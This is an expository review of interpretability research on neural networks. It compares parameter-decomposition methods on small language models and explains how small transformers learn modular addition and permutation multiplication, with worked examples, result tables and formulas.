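Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, choose among possible splits by removing pieces and checking whether the network still makes the same predictions. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition. It looks for pieces, or parameter components, that meet four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
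- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- The network can lose the rest in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing its output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one, so it reads along a direction v and writes along a direction u, turning an incoming vector x into (v·x)u. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share neurons in superposition. A leftover term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix. Training keeps this term small, and the method always treats it as removable.

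A second neural network then uses the original model's activations to estimate each piece's importance, from 0 to 1, at each position in a text. A piece can have any strength from its importance up to 1, so a piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength and one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

During training, the method repeatedly picks strengths within these ranges, rebuilds the weights and compares the new predictions with the original ones. It picks some strengths at random and others with an adversary, a search procedure that adjusts them step by step to make the new predictions as different as possible from the original ones. Training then changes the pieces and their importances to shrink the difference, while penalising high importance.

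A further penalty applies to pieces that are often important. Without it, one rank-one piece can combine two unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece seemed to do one thing when incoming activations pointed along its read direction and another when they pointed the opposite way.

In the small network, these requirements favour the split by unit. At (1, 2), the second unit receives 1 − 2 = −1 and is off. Scaling the piece that sends it this difference to any strength from 0 to 1 still gives the unit zero or less, so that piece is unnecessary. The split by input needs both pieces here, because removing the x1 piece lowers the score from 4.5 to 2.5 and removing the x2 piece lowers it to −2.5.

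But the result depends on which inputs the method uses. On the three data points where x2 was half of x1, another split looks even better. One piece takes x1 and sends 1.5·x1 to the first unit and 0.5·x1 to the second. The other computes 0.5·x1 − x2, subtracts it from what the first unit receives and adds it to what the second receives. The two pieces add up to the original weights, and the second computes zero on all three points. The first piece is therefore enough for every input in the data, and an adversary could not change the output by restoring the second. But the first piece doesn't show that the network computes a sum and a difference, and at (1, 2) the second piece is needed too. Although this method describes weights, it has the same weakness as activation reading when the data are too narrow.

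### Why the removals have to work in any combination

Suppose we split the last step of the small network into two pieces, one with the weight of 2 on h1 and the other with the weight of −3 on h2. At (3, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 2, so the first piece adds 6 to the score and the second subtracts 6. That leaves only the constant, so the score is 0.5.

| Pieces kept at (3, 1) | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
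| Both | 0.5 | yes |
| Neither | 0.5 | yes |
| Only the piece for h1 | 6.5 | yes |
| Only the piece for h2 | −5.5 | no |

A method that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together could mark both pieces as unimportant, and the constant alone would then seem to explain the "yes". That explanation is right at (0, 1), where both units are off, but at (3, 1) both units are on and their contributions to the score cancel. The stricter test of Bushnaq and colleagues counts both pieces as important because removing either one alone changes the score.

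The stricter test also rules out a form of cheating. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training example, fit it to reproduce the network's output on that example, and mark it as important only there. A final piece would make all the pieces sum to the network's weights. With only the important piece switched on, this would match every training output perfectly, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to the network's internals. The stricter test catches this because an adversary can switch on the pieces for other examples, which makes the output wrong.

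If a decomposition passes the test, explanations of separate predictions should fit together. Suppose five pieces are enough for one input and seven for another. The combined set should then work for both, because including pieces that an input doesn't need shouldn't change the network's output for that input. Without this property, explanations of separate predictions might never combine into an explanation of the whole network.

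The requirement seems to prevent a common problem with dictionaries of features, where a larger dictionary splits broad features into narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, and it used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time. The number of features in transcoders, by contrast, grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that the number of pieces used reflects something about the network and not just a setting the researcher chose.

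### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers, but not the ones that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to scores. Of the 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. Each position in a text used about 205 pieces on average.

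To see how much of the original model these pieces captured, they measured the rebuilt model's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next token. They also expressed each loss as a share of the original model's training compute. A share of 8%, for example, means that the rebuilt model predicts only as well as the original did after 8% of its training.

| Pieces used, without the leftover | Loss | Training compute recovered |
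|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths within the allowed ranges | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The gap between a loss of 3.02 and one of 2.71 represents a lot of compute, because late in training a model needs a great deal of it for each small improvement. The pieces that the method lists for a prediction therefore reproduce the model's general competence much better than its finer distinctions. Few other methods have been evaluated by the share of training compute they recover. One that has, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly all of their model, so their 8% to 27% compares well, although the two models may not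 have used their training compute equally efficiently.

The adversarial test was less encouraging. Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for longer and measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
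| 320 | 40.2 |

At 0.83, the altered model typically assigns about 2.3 times less probability than the original to the tokens the original predicts. At 40, it assigns more than 10^17 times less. The adversary could change each piece only to the extent that the method had marked it as unimportant, so some combinations of these pieces matter enormously.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition should be more robust, but they don't want it to withstand every attack. Thousands of unused pieces each add a little noise, and an adversary can make all of it push in the same direction, as a worst-case bound assumes errors do. They suggest asking instead whether the decomposition withstands the removals that researchers are likely to make. That standard is sensible for testing one explanation by removing a few pieces. It is less reassuring for combining many explanations, because each combination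 is a new set of pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for that.

They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. For a given number of active elements, the pieces raised the loss less than transcoder features did, under three ways of counting the elements. However, they had trained the pieces to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained and tested both on the same range of objectives, the advantage disappeared, though the pieces did better on objectives not used in training. A better argument for parameter decomposition than compactness is that every combination of pieces is a possible setting of the original network's weights, whereas a transcoder is a different network that may compute its output in a different way.

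A piece can also span several components that other methods treat as single units. Wang and colleagues described GPT-2's circuit in terms of whole attention heads, but most of the pieces that set attention in this model have weight in every head of their layer. In the second layer, one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Both pieces are important at more than 96% of positions, so they would appear in the explanation of almost any prediction.

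### Closing an angle bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction by looking for a small set of pieces that still produced it even when an adversary chose the strengths of the others.

The second layer carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", partly through a general tendency to attend to recent tokens and partly through a piece that responds to punctuation and other boundaries. This information helps the third layer search for an opening delimiter. Removing the third layer's attention output pieces at "v" lowers the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicts a closing bracket but has lost the information about which kind. Two later feed-forward pieces specifically favour ">", and removing both lowers its probability to 0.046.

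The choice of test also strongly affects the explanation in this example. Removing the second layer's attention output pieces at "v" from the original model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so these pieces are important. But when Bushnaq and colleagues ran only the pieces in their graph, at the strengths given by their importances, removing the same pieces left the probability at about 1, which would suggest that they did nothing. When an adversary set the strengths of the pieces outside the graph, removing the attention output pieces lowered the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

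The more lenient test also produces a much shorter explanation, with only 14 pieces for the whole prediction. It is easy to follow and gives the right answer under the conditions used to find it, but it fails completely against an adversary. The graph that withstood an adversary has 162 pieces, even though it covers a simpler case, predicting ">" straight after "u". An explanation short enough to understand quickly may therefore leave out most of what the prediction depended on.

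### Influence is not the same as computation

Bushnaq and colleagues connect the pieces in attribution graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues, and argue that no such graph fully explains a computation. A graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the rule that relates them, so we can't calculate the output from the graph alone. For the small network at (2, 1), a graph would show h1 adding 4 and h2 subtracting 3, but not that h2 turns off when x1 falls below x2. Without that rule, we can't work out the score at (1, 2).

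The strengths in the graph can also mislead, because Bushnaq and colleagues calculate them from gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes. At (1, 2), a tiny change in x1 has no effect through h2, because that unit is off, but raising x1 to 3 turns the unit on and subtracts 3 from the score. A similar problem arises when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token. A small change then barely affects the head, but removing the information that made the head attend to that token could have a large effect.

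In their view, a full explanation would be an algorithm equivalent to the network's own. This would require describing how the pieces interact at each non-linear step, which they have only begun to study. By this standard, nearly all published explanations of language model predictions are incomplete, including their own account of the angle bracket. An incomplete explanation can still correctly identify what a prediction depended on.

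If the pieces are real parts of the mechanism, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six pieces in one feed-forward matrix that mattered mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and rarely on the same character elsewhere. They kept one piece's read direction but replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

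Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The hand edit needed no training examples beyond those used for the decomposition, and its effect was predictable, which is some evidence that the piece's label is accurate. But the researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them, and they call the example cherry-picked.

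### Choosing pieces by what the activations contain

Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone can't show which pieces a model uses. In the clinic example, the weight of −3 on h2 is the largest in the network, but it never affects a prediction because x1 doesn't exceed x2 for any real patient. Someone who read only the weights would give it a prominent place in the explanation.

The objection is strongest against methods that use no data. Bushnaq and colleagues' method already uses data to decide which pieces matter, and it would mark that weight as unimportant for every patient. Cao and colleagues object more specifically that nothing in this method ties a piece to the information it reads or writes, and that training relies heavily on the model's final output, which may be many layers away from the matrix under study.

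Their alternative is activation-supported parameter decomposition. It learns features of the activations, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each one with a rank-one piece of a weight matrix. The piece is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. Training has two main goals, which are to rebuild the activations from the features and to rebuild the matrix's output from the pieces that are on:

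rebuilt output = sum, over the active pieces, of (v·x)·u

The second goal concerns the matrix's own output, so the training signal does not have to pass through the later layers, which makes the method practical for larger models. Cao and colleagues tested it on one feed-forward matrix of Gemma 2 2B and one attention matrix of Qwen 3 8B, using 36,864 pieces for each matrix, with an average of 32 active at a time.

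They compared it with their own run of adversarial decomposition on the same matrices. They also included a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of their method in which the direction a piece reads also determines when it is on. The comparison used four measures:

- In the intruder test, a language model sees four texts that activate a piece and one that activates a different piece, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.2.
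- Overlap measures how often two pieces respond to the same tokens, so lower is better.
- The match score measures whether a piece responds to the same kind of text as the output feature it most affects, with zero for a random pairing.
- Edit precision measures how well deleting pieces changes a chosen feature without changing others, relative to deleting random pieces.

| Measure | Model | Activation-supported | Transcoder | Adversarial |
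|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | Gemma | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Intruder test | Qwen | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Overlap | Gemma | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Overlap | Qwen | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Match | Gemma | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Match | Qwen | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Edit precision | Gemma | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Edit precision | Qwen | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Adversarial decomposition did little better than chance on most of these measures. Cao and colleagues also tried counting only pieces with an importance above 0.1, which had helped in the original work, but the results barely changed. This suggests that the method doesn't yet scale to models of this size, at least when applied to one matrix at a time. But Cao and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and adversarial decomposition is difficult to train, so it might do better with more tuning.

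The transcoder matches or beats the new method on several measures, so much of the new method's advantage over adversarial decomposition may come from training on a matrix's own output, and less from tying pieces to separately learned features. However, adding that training signal to adversarial decomposition helped only a little.

The edits were also less precise than the ratios make them seem. On Qwen, deleting the chosen pieces was 6.7 times as precise as deleting random ones, but only about 5% of the total change in the dictionary's features fell on the one Cao and colleagues wanted to change.

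None of the four measures tests whether unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, which is the property Bushnaq and colleagues most wanted. Cao and colleagues do not require this property or that their pieces add up to the original weights. Their pieces are therefore not strictly parameter components, and they could describe what the matrix does on typical text while missing what it would do on other inputs. When Cao and colleagues added a requirement about random removals to the transcoder, its score on Qwen's intruder test fell from 0.60 to 0.22. They still think the requirement may be valuable because it makes pieces independent and discourages splitting, but adapting it to their method would take considerable work.

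Tying pieces to activation features also brings back the worry that the model may not use some of those features, such as "blue square". A piece paired with such a feature would get too narrow a label.

### The indirect-object circuit in pieces

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and returned to the sentence about Mary and John. They looked for pieces that performed the function of each head Wang and colleagues had identified.

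In one S-inhibition head, Cao and colleagues found a query piece that responds to prepositions and a key piece that responds to names and pronouns, more strongly when these are repeated. When they deleted this pair from the weights, the head paid much less attention to the second "John". They also traced inputs to this head back to pieces in two earlier heads that detect repetition. These findings add detail to the original circuit but are not an independent discovery of it. Cao and colleagues measured how the deletions changed the attention pattern but not how they affected the predicted name, so the deletions show only that the pieces shape a head's attention.

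The pieces are sometimes too general to explain the answer. In a name mover head, the piece at "Mary" with the largest estimated effect responds to words for women. It promotes female names and suppresses male ones, so it could help the model choose Mary over John but not over Anne. Cao and colleagues found no piece specific to "Mary". They also found none for "the token after John", which would have made their account of another head more exact. They suggest that using more pieces might reveal them.

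### Training a network with few weights

Another option is to train networks whose individual weights are easier to explain than those of ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues did this in 2025 with a transformer for Python code, forcing about 99% of its weights to zero during training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the result as a model with compact, readable circuits but only some ability to predict text. Drori later combined a sparse core with a dense output layer, which recovers more of the performance than a fully sparse design.

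Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to identify those places from the nearby tokens. For one weight, the best program only checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

To score a program, they removed the weight everywhere except at the positions the program picked out, then removed it only at those positions. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only at the chosen positions leaves a rise of 1, the program has recovered 90% of the effect. If keeping it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 8, those positions account for 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A program passed if it scored at least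 75% and picked out no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a program could pass by picking out every position, which would recover the whole effect without explaining it.

The last column of the table requires a weight's average score to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
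| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's share of reliably explained weights is about six times the dense model's. Using a different language model to write the programs changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models. The gap between sparse and dense models is therefore much more meaningful than the exact rates.

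Weights with larger effects were easier to explain, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed reliably. One neuron in the code model responds mostly to numbers, and its nine non-zero input weights have separate roles, including some for numbers with one, two or three digits. A list of top-activating inputs would suggest the label "detects numbers", which hides these differences.

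The test shows when a weight matters but not what it does. In the small network, "when x1 is greater than x2" describes exactly when the weight of −3 on h2 matters, but it doesn't show that the weight counts against "yes". The programs also use only nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an unclosed quotation". Some of the unexplained weights may have simple roles that the programs couldn't describe.

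Even in the best case, about 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description, and a prediction may depend on many of them. A sparse model is also a different network with its own learned function, so explaining its answer does not explain why one of the dense models that people use gave the same answer.

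## Working one case by both routes

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. When the numbers run from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. A small network can learn this rule, and researchers can run the network on every possible input, so several groups have used the task to look for a short formula for a learned function. They read activations for clues and check the formula against the weights.

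### A formula from periodic activations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon memorised its training pairs but began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

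Nanda and colleagues recorded the finished network's activations for every pair and found that they rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. They then used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. The starting vectors for the numbers contained only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave with frequency 14 completes 14 cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113.

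This suggested a formula for the score of each candidate answer c:

score(c) ≈ sum, over the five frequencies k, of α_k·cos(w_k·(a + b − c)), where w_k = 2πk/113

Each α_k is a fixed strength. For each frequency, the network would compute the formula in three steps.

1. The starting vectors place a and b on a circle, at the angles w·a and w·b.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into cos(w·(a + b)) and sin(w·(a + b)).
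3. The last weights multiply the two results by cos(w·c) and sin(w·c) and add them, which gives cos(w·(a + b − c)).

We can work out 100 + 50 by hand if we treat the five terms as equally strong. (In the network, the strongest is about 1.6 times as large as the weakest.)

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
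| 36 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 29 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Every wave peaks at 37. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones, since the wave with frequency 14 gives 29 a score of 0.998. But the waves rarely peak together anywhere else, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, total only 2.6.

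The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. The weights support the last step directly, because the matrix that turns hidden activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The evidence for the second step comes from activations. When Nanda and colleagues read the hidden layer along the ten directions that these weights use, the sines and cosines of w·(a + b) explained over 90% of the variance in the readings.

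They also tested the formula by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The network can therefore solve the task without the rest, but the improvement also shows that the formula only approximates the learned function and performs addition slightly better than the trained network does.

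Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to track a change during training that accuracy did not show. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The periodic mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed flat. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, this makes the explanation fruitful as well as accurate.

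### Clock and pizza

A network can place numbers on circles and answer every question correctly without using this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 58. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network multiply quantities computed from a and b. The other gave both numbers a fixed, equal weight, so its later layers received only the average of their vectors.

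The ordinary network used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

The other network used the "pizza" method, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is at 15° and about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling its angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like pizza slices.

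The two methods give different formulas for the score at a single frequency:

clock: cos(w·(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w·(a − b)/2)|·cos(w·(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 all have midpoints at the centre, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but the factor can fall to 0.027, which leaves almost no difference between the right score and the wrong ones at that frequency. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others.

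Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the fixed-attention network but not in the ordinary one. They then kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who looked only at the circles in the starting vectors, or only at the answers, would have had no reason to doubt the clock formula.

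The choice of formula also changes the explanation of a single prediction. In both formulas, 37 wins because the waves peak there, but only the pizza formula implies that the distance between a and b affects its margin. These two methods don't cover every network that Zhong and colleagues trained. Some networks did not arrange the numbers in circles, and others ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel.

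### The feed-forward layer as a sum of rectangles

Zhong and colleagues ran the feed-forward layer on every input and established that it doubles the midpoint's angle, but they did not explain how a layer of ReLU units does this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains it from the weights of a similar network with fixed attention and 512 hidden units.

Each unit works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase φ, an angle that determines which inputs activate it most. If s is half the angle of a + b, the unit's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s + φ)). The unit then contributes to the score for c in proportion to cos(t + 2φ), where t is the angle of c. Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase in the outgoing weights was almost exactly twice the incoming one, and that the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the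 units therefore approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(2s − t), with φ going once around the circle

Since 2s is the angle of a + b, the right-hand side is the cosine the network needs. Each unit acts like one rectangle in the usual estimate of the area under a curve. The unit's phase sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width.

When s and t are both zero, the exact answer is 2/3, or about 0.67. With eight units spaced 45° apart, only the unit at phase 0 contributes, and the sum is 2π/8, or about 0.79. With 16 units, the sum is about 0.69.

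In the trained network, the average error of this approximation was between 3% and 5% at each of the four main frequencies. Yip and colleagues measured this by trying every input, but they also derived an error bound from the phases and weights alone. The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can depart from the top of each rectangle. The bounds were between 48% and 70%, or 11 to 16 times the actual error. They are loose because they don't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles cancelling, and many of the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues are loose for the same reason. Yip and colleagues count any bound under 100% as informative, because an explanation that captured nothing about the layer could not produce one with so little computation.

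The closer look also showed that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance across all the network's scores, while the pizza formula explained 86%, even though this was supposed to be a pizza network. The cause was a weaker wave in most units, at twice their main frequency. This wave supports the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza method fails, so the combined scores depend much less on a − b.

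Zhong and colleagues had seen extra circles of this kind and concluded that they mattered little to the final prediction, since the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy in one test. Both findings can be right, because the extra waves may change the scores a good deal but seldom change which answer scores highest.

Yip and colleagues then trained 150 more networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit's incoming and outgoing weights had the same main frequency. In those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% at 82% of the main frequencies. Numerical integration is therefore a common solution, but someone explaining a new network would still need to check that it applies.

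### Multiplying permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose members combine according to a few simple rules. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other. A network that learns to combine them must pick the right result for each of 14,400 ordered pairs. Two research teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, on this task and reached different explanations.

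Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their rearrangements. Such a set of matrices is called a representation. To score a candidate c, the network would multiply the matrices for a, b and the reverse of c, then add up the diagonal of the result to get its trace. If c is right, the three matrices cancel out and the trace is as large as possible. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w·(a + b − c)).

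The traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Chughtai and colleagues also found the entries of the combined matrix in the hidden activations. Removing the part of the activations that matched the main representation's combined matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched only a or only b had no effect.

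In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) could find no matrix multiplication in these networks, apart from a simple calculation of whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Nearly every hidden unit took only a few values. Each value corresponded to a coset, a set of rearrangements that share some property, such as moving the first item to the fifth place.

For example, one unit might check whether the combined rearrangement moves item 1 to place 5. Suppose places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and b, which acts first, moves item 1 to place 2. The unit adds 2, then subtracts the value of the place whose item a moves to place 5. If that is also place 2, the total is zero and the unit stays off. If it is place 4, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the unit turns on, which is evidence against any candidate that has item 1 in place 5. If it is place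 1, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The unit then stays off despite the mismatch, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed. Checks for all 25 combinations of item and place are together enough to identify any rearrangement.

### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

The two accounts predict almost the same scores. In the main representation, the trace equals the number of items left in place, minus one. Suppose the right result is the order B A D C E. The candidate B A C D E agrees with it in three places, so its trace is 2, while the right answer agrees in all five and has a trace of 4. But units that check items and places also raise a candidate's score in proportion to the number of places that agree, so a close match between the scores and the traces doesn't show which calculation produced the scores.

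Stander and colleagues therefore put more weight on what the units did and on interventions, which they ran on 128 networks.

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the vectors for the first and second input | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

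The coset account predicts all of these. In particular, a unit that only has to distinguish zero from non-zero should work better with the absolute value, which keeps negative totals non-zero, and the loss did fall. According to Stander and colleagues, the representation account does not predict this. When they removed the units that didn't follow the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks.

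Each team thus had activation evidence and successful interventions. But the interventions had mostly tested whether the parts of an explanation mattered. Choosing between the explanations required a test for which they predicted different results.

### Testing the accounts with proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy. They also found structure in how the units fit together that both teams had missed.

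Their account starts with a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. For the main representation, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each hidden unit uses a pair of vectors from the set, and a complete circuit needs at least one unit for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled to find that networks learned this representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The account explains the difference, because the other representation's smallest set has ten vectors and so requires at least 100 units.

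If a network has this structure exactly, the score for c depends only on how c differs from the right answer, whatever a and b are. So a network that is right on one pair is right on all 14,400. The proof builds an idealised network with this structure, checks it on one pair, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's. It certifies an input only if the right answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than that bound.

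Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 trained networks, all of which were in fact fully accurate.

| Proof based on | Average certified accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average in the second row combines bounds of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks with bounds of zero for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from their account, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no unit. The bound averaged 91.7% across the 55 networks without such departures.

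They did not build an informative proof from either earlier account alone. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained the ReLU step, and the coset account allows many choices of weights, some of which would not work. Yet all the networks had the properties that both teams reported, and a unit's response to one input has both properties exactly when it comes from a set of vectors like this. The teams had described different aspects of the same weights, and neither had fully explained how the units combine.

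The zero bound for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how the informal explanation was turned into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version may have been needlessly pessimistic, and they were comparing rival explanations with their own. The high bounds are much harder to dispute, because a proof of this kind can't certify more accuracy than a network has.

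Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. An intervention can therefore produce the result an explanation predicts even when the explanation is wrong.

### Recovering a formula automatically

People found all these formulas by studying activations and weights, often with considerable effort. Symbolic regression tries to automate the last step by searching through combinations of simple operations, such as addition, squares and cosines, for a short expression that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, points out that this generally fails for classifiers. A network may decide whether a point is inside a circle by calculating x1² + x2², but its output is a complicated function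 of that quantity, running from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

Wetzel solves this by looking for any expression that encodes the same concept, even if its values differ from the network's. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) describes this search and applies it to internal activations. At each point, the method calculates the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest, and scales it to length 1. It then looks for a short expression whose scaled gradients are as close as possible to the network's.

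At (3, 4), the gradient of x1² + x2² is (6, 8), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Any steadily increasing function of x1² + x2² has the same scaled gradient there. The search can therefore recover the quantity without information about how the network converts it to an output. For the same reason, it can't distinguish x1² + x2² from its square root, and it doesn't give the threshold for a "yes", which must be found separately.

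The small network from the earlier sections would be a harder case. Its scaled gradient jumps at the boundary of each linear region, so a short smooth expression could match it only roughly. Where both units are off, the gradient is zero and has no direction to match. Modular addition is hard for a different reason. Its inputs are separate tokens, with no input between 36 and 37, so the gradient exists only with respect to the tokens' vectors, and someone would first have to discover the circles.

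Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the formulas to other tasks and kinds of network, still with simple arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained to produce a picture of the answer from pictures of the two numbers. It reports that the model encodes the images as periodic features and combines them with the same trigonometric identities. The analysis covers the simplest version, in which each number always has the same picture and the model can produce its answer in one step, so it doesn't show how far the method would apply to an ordinary image generator.

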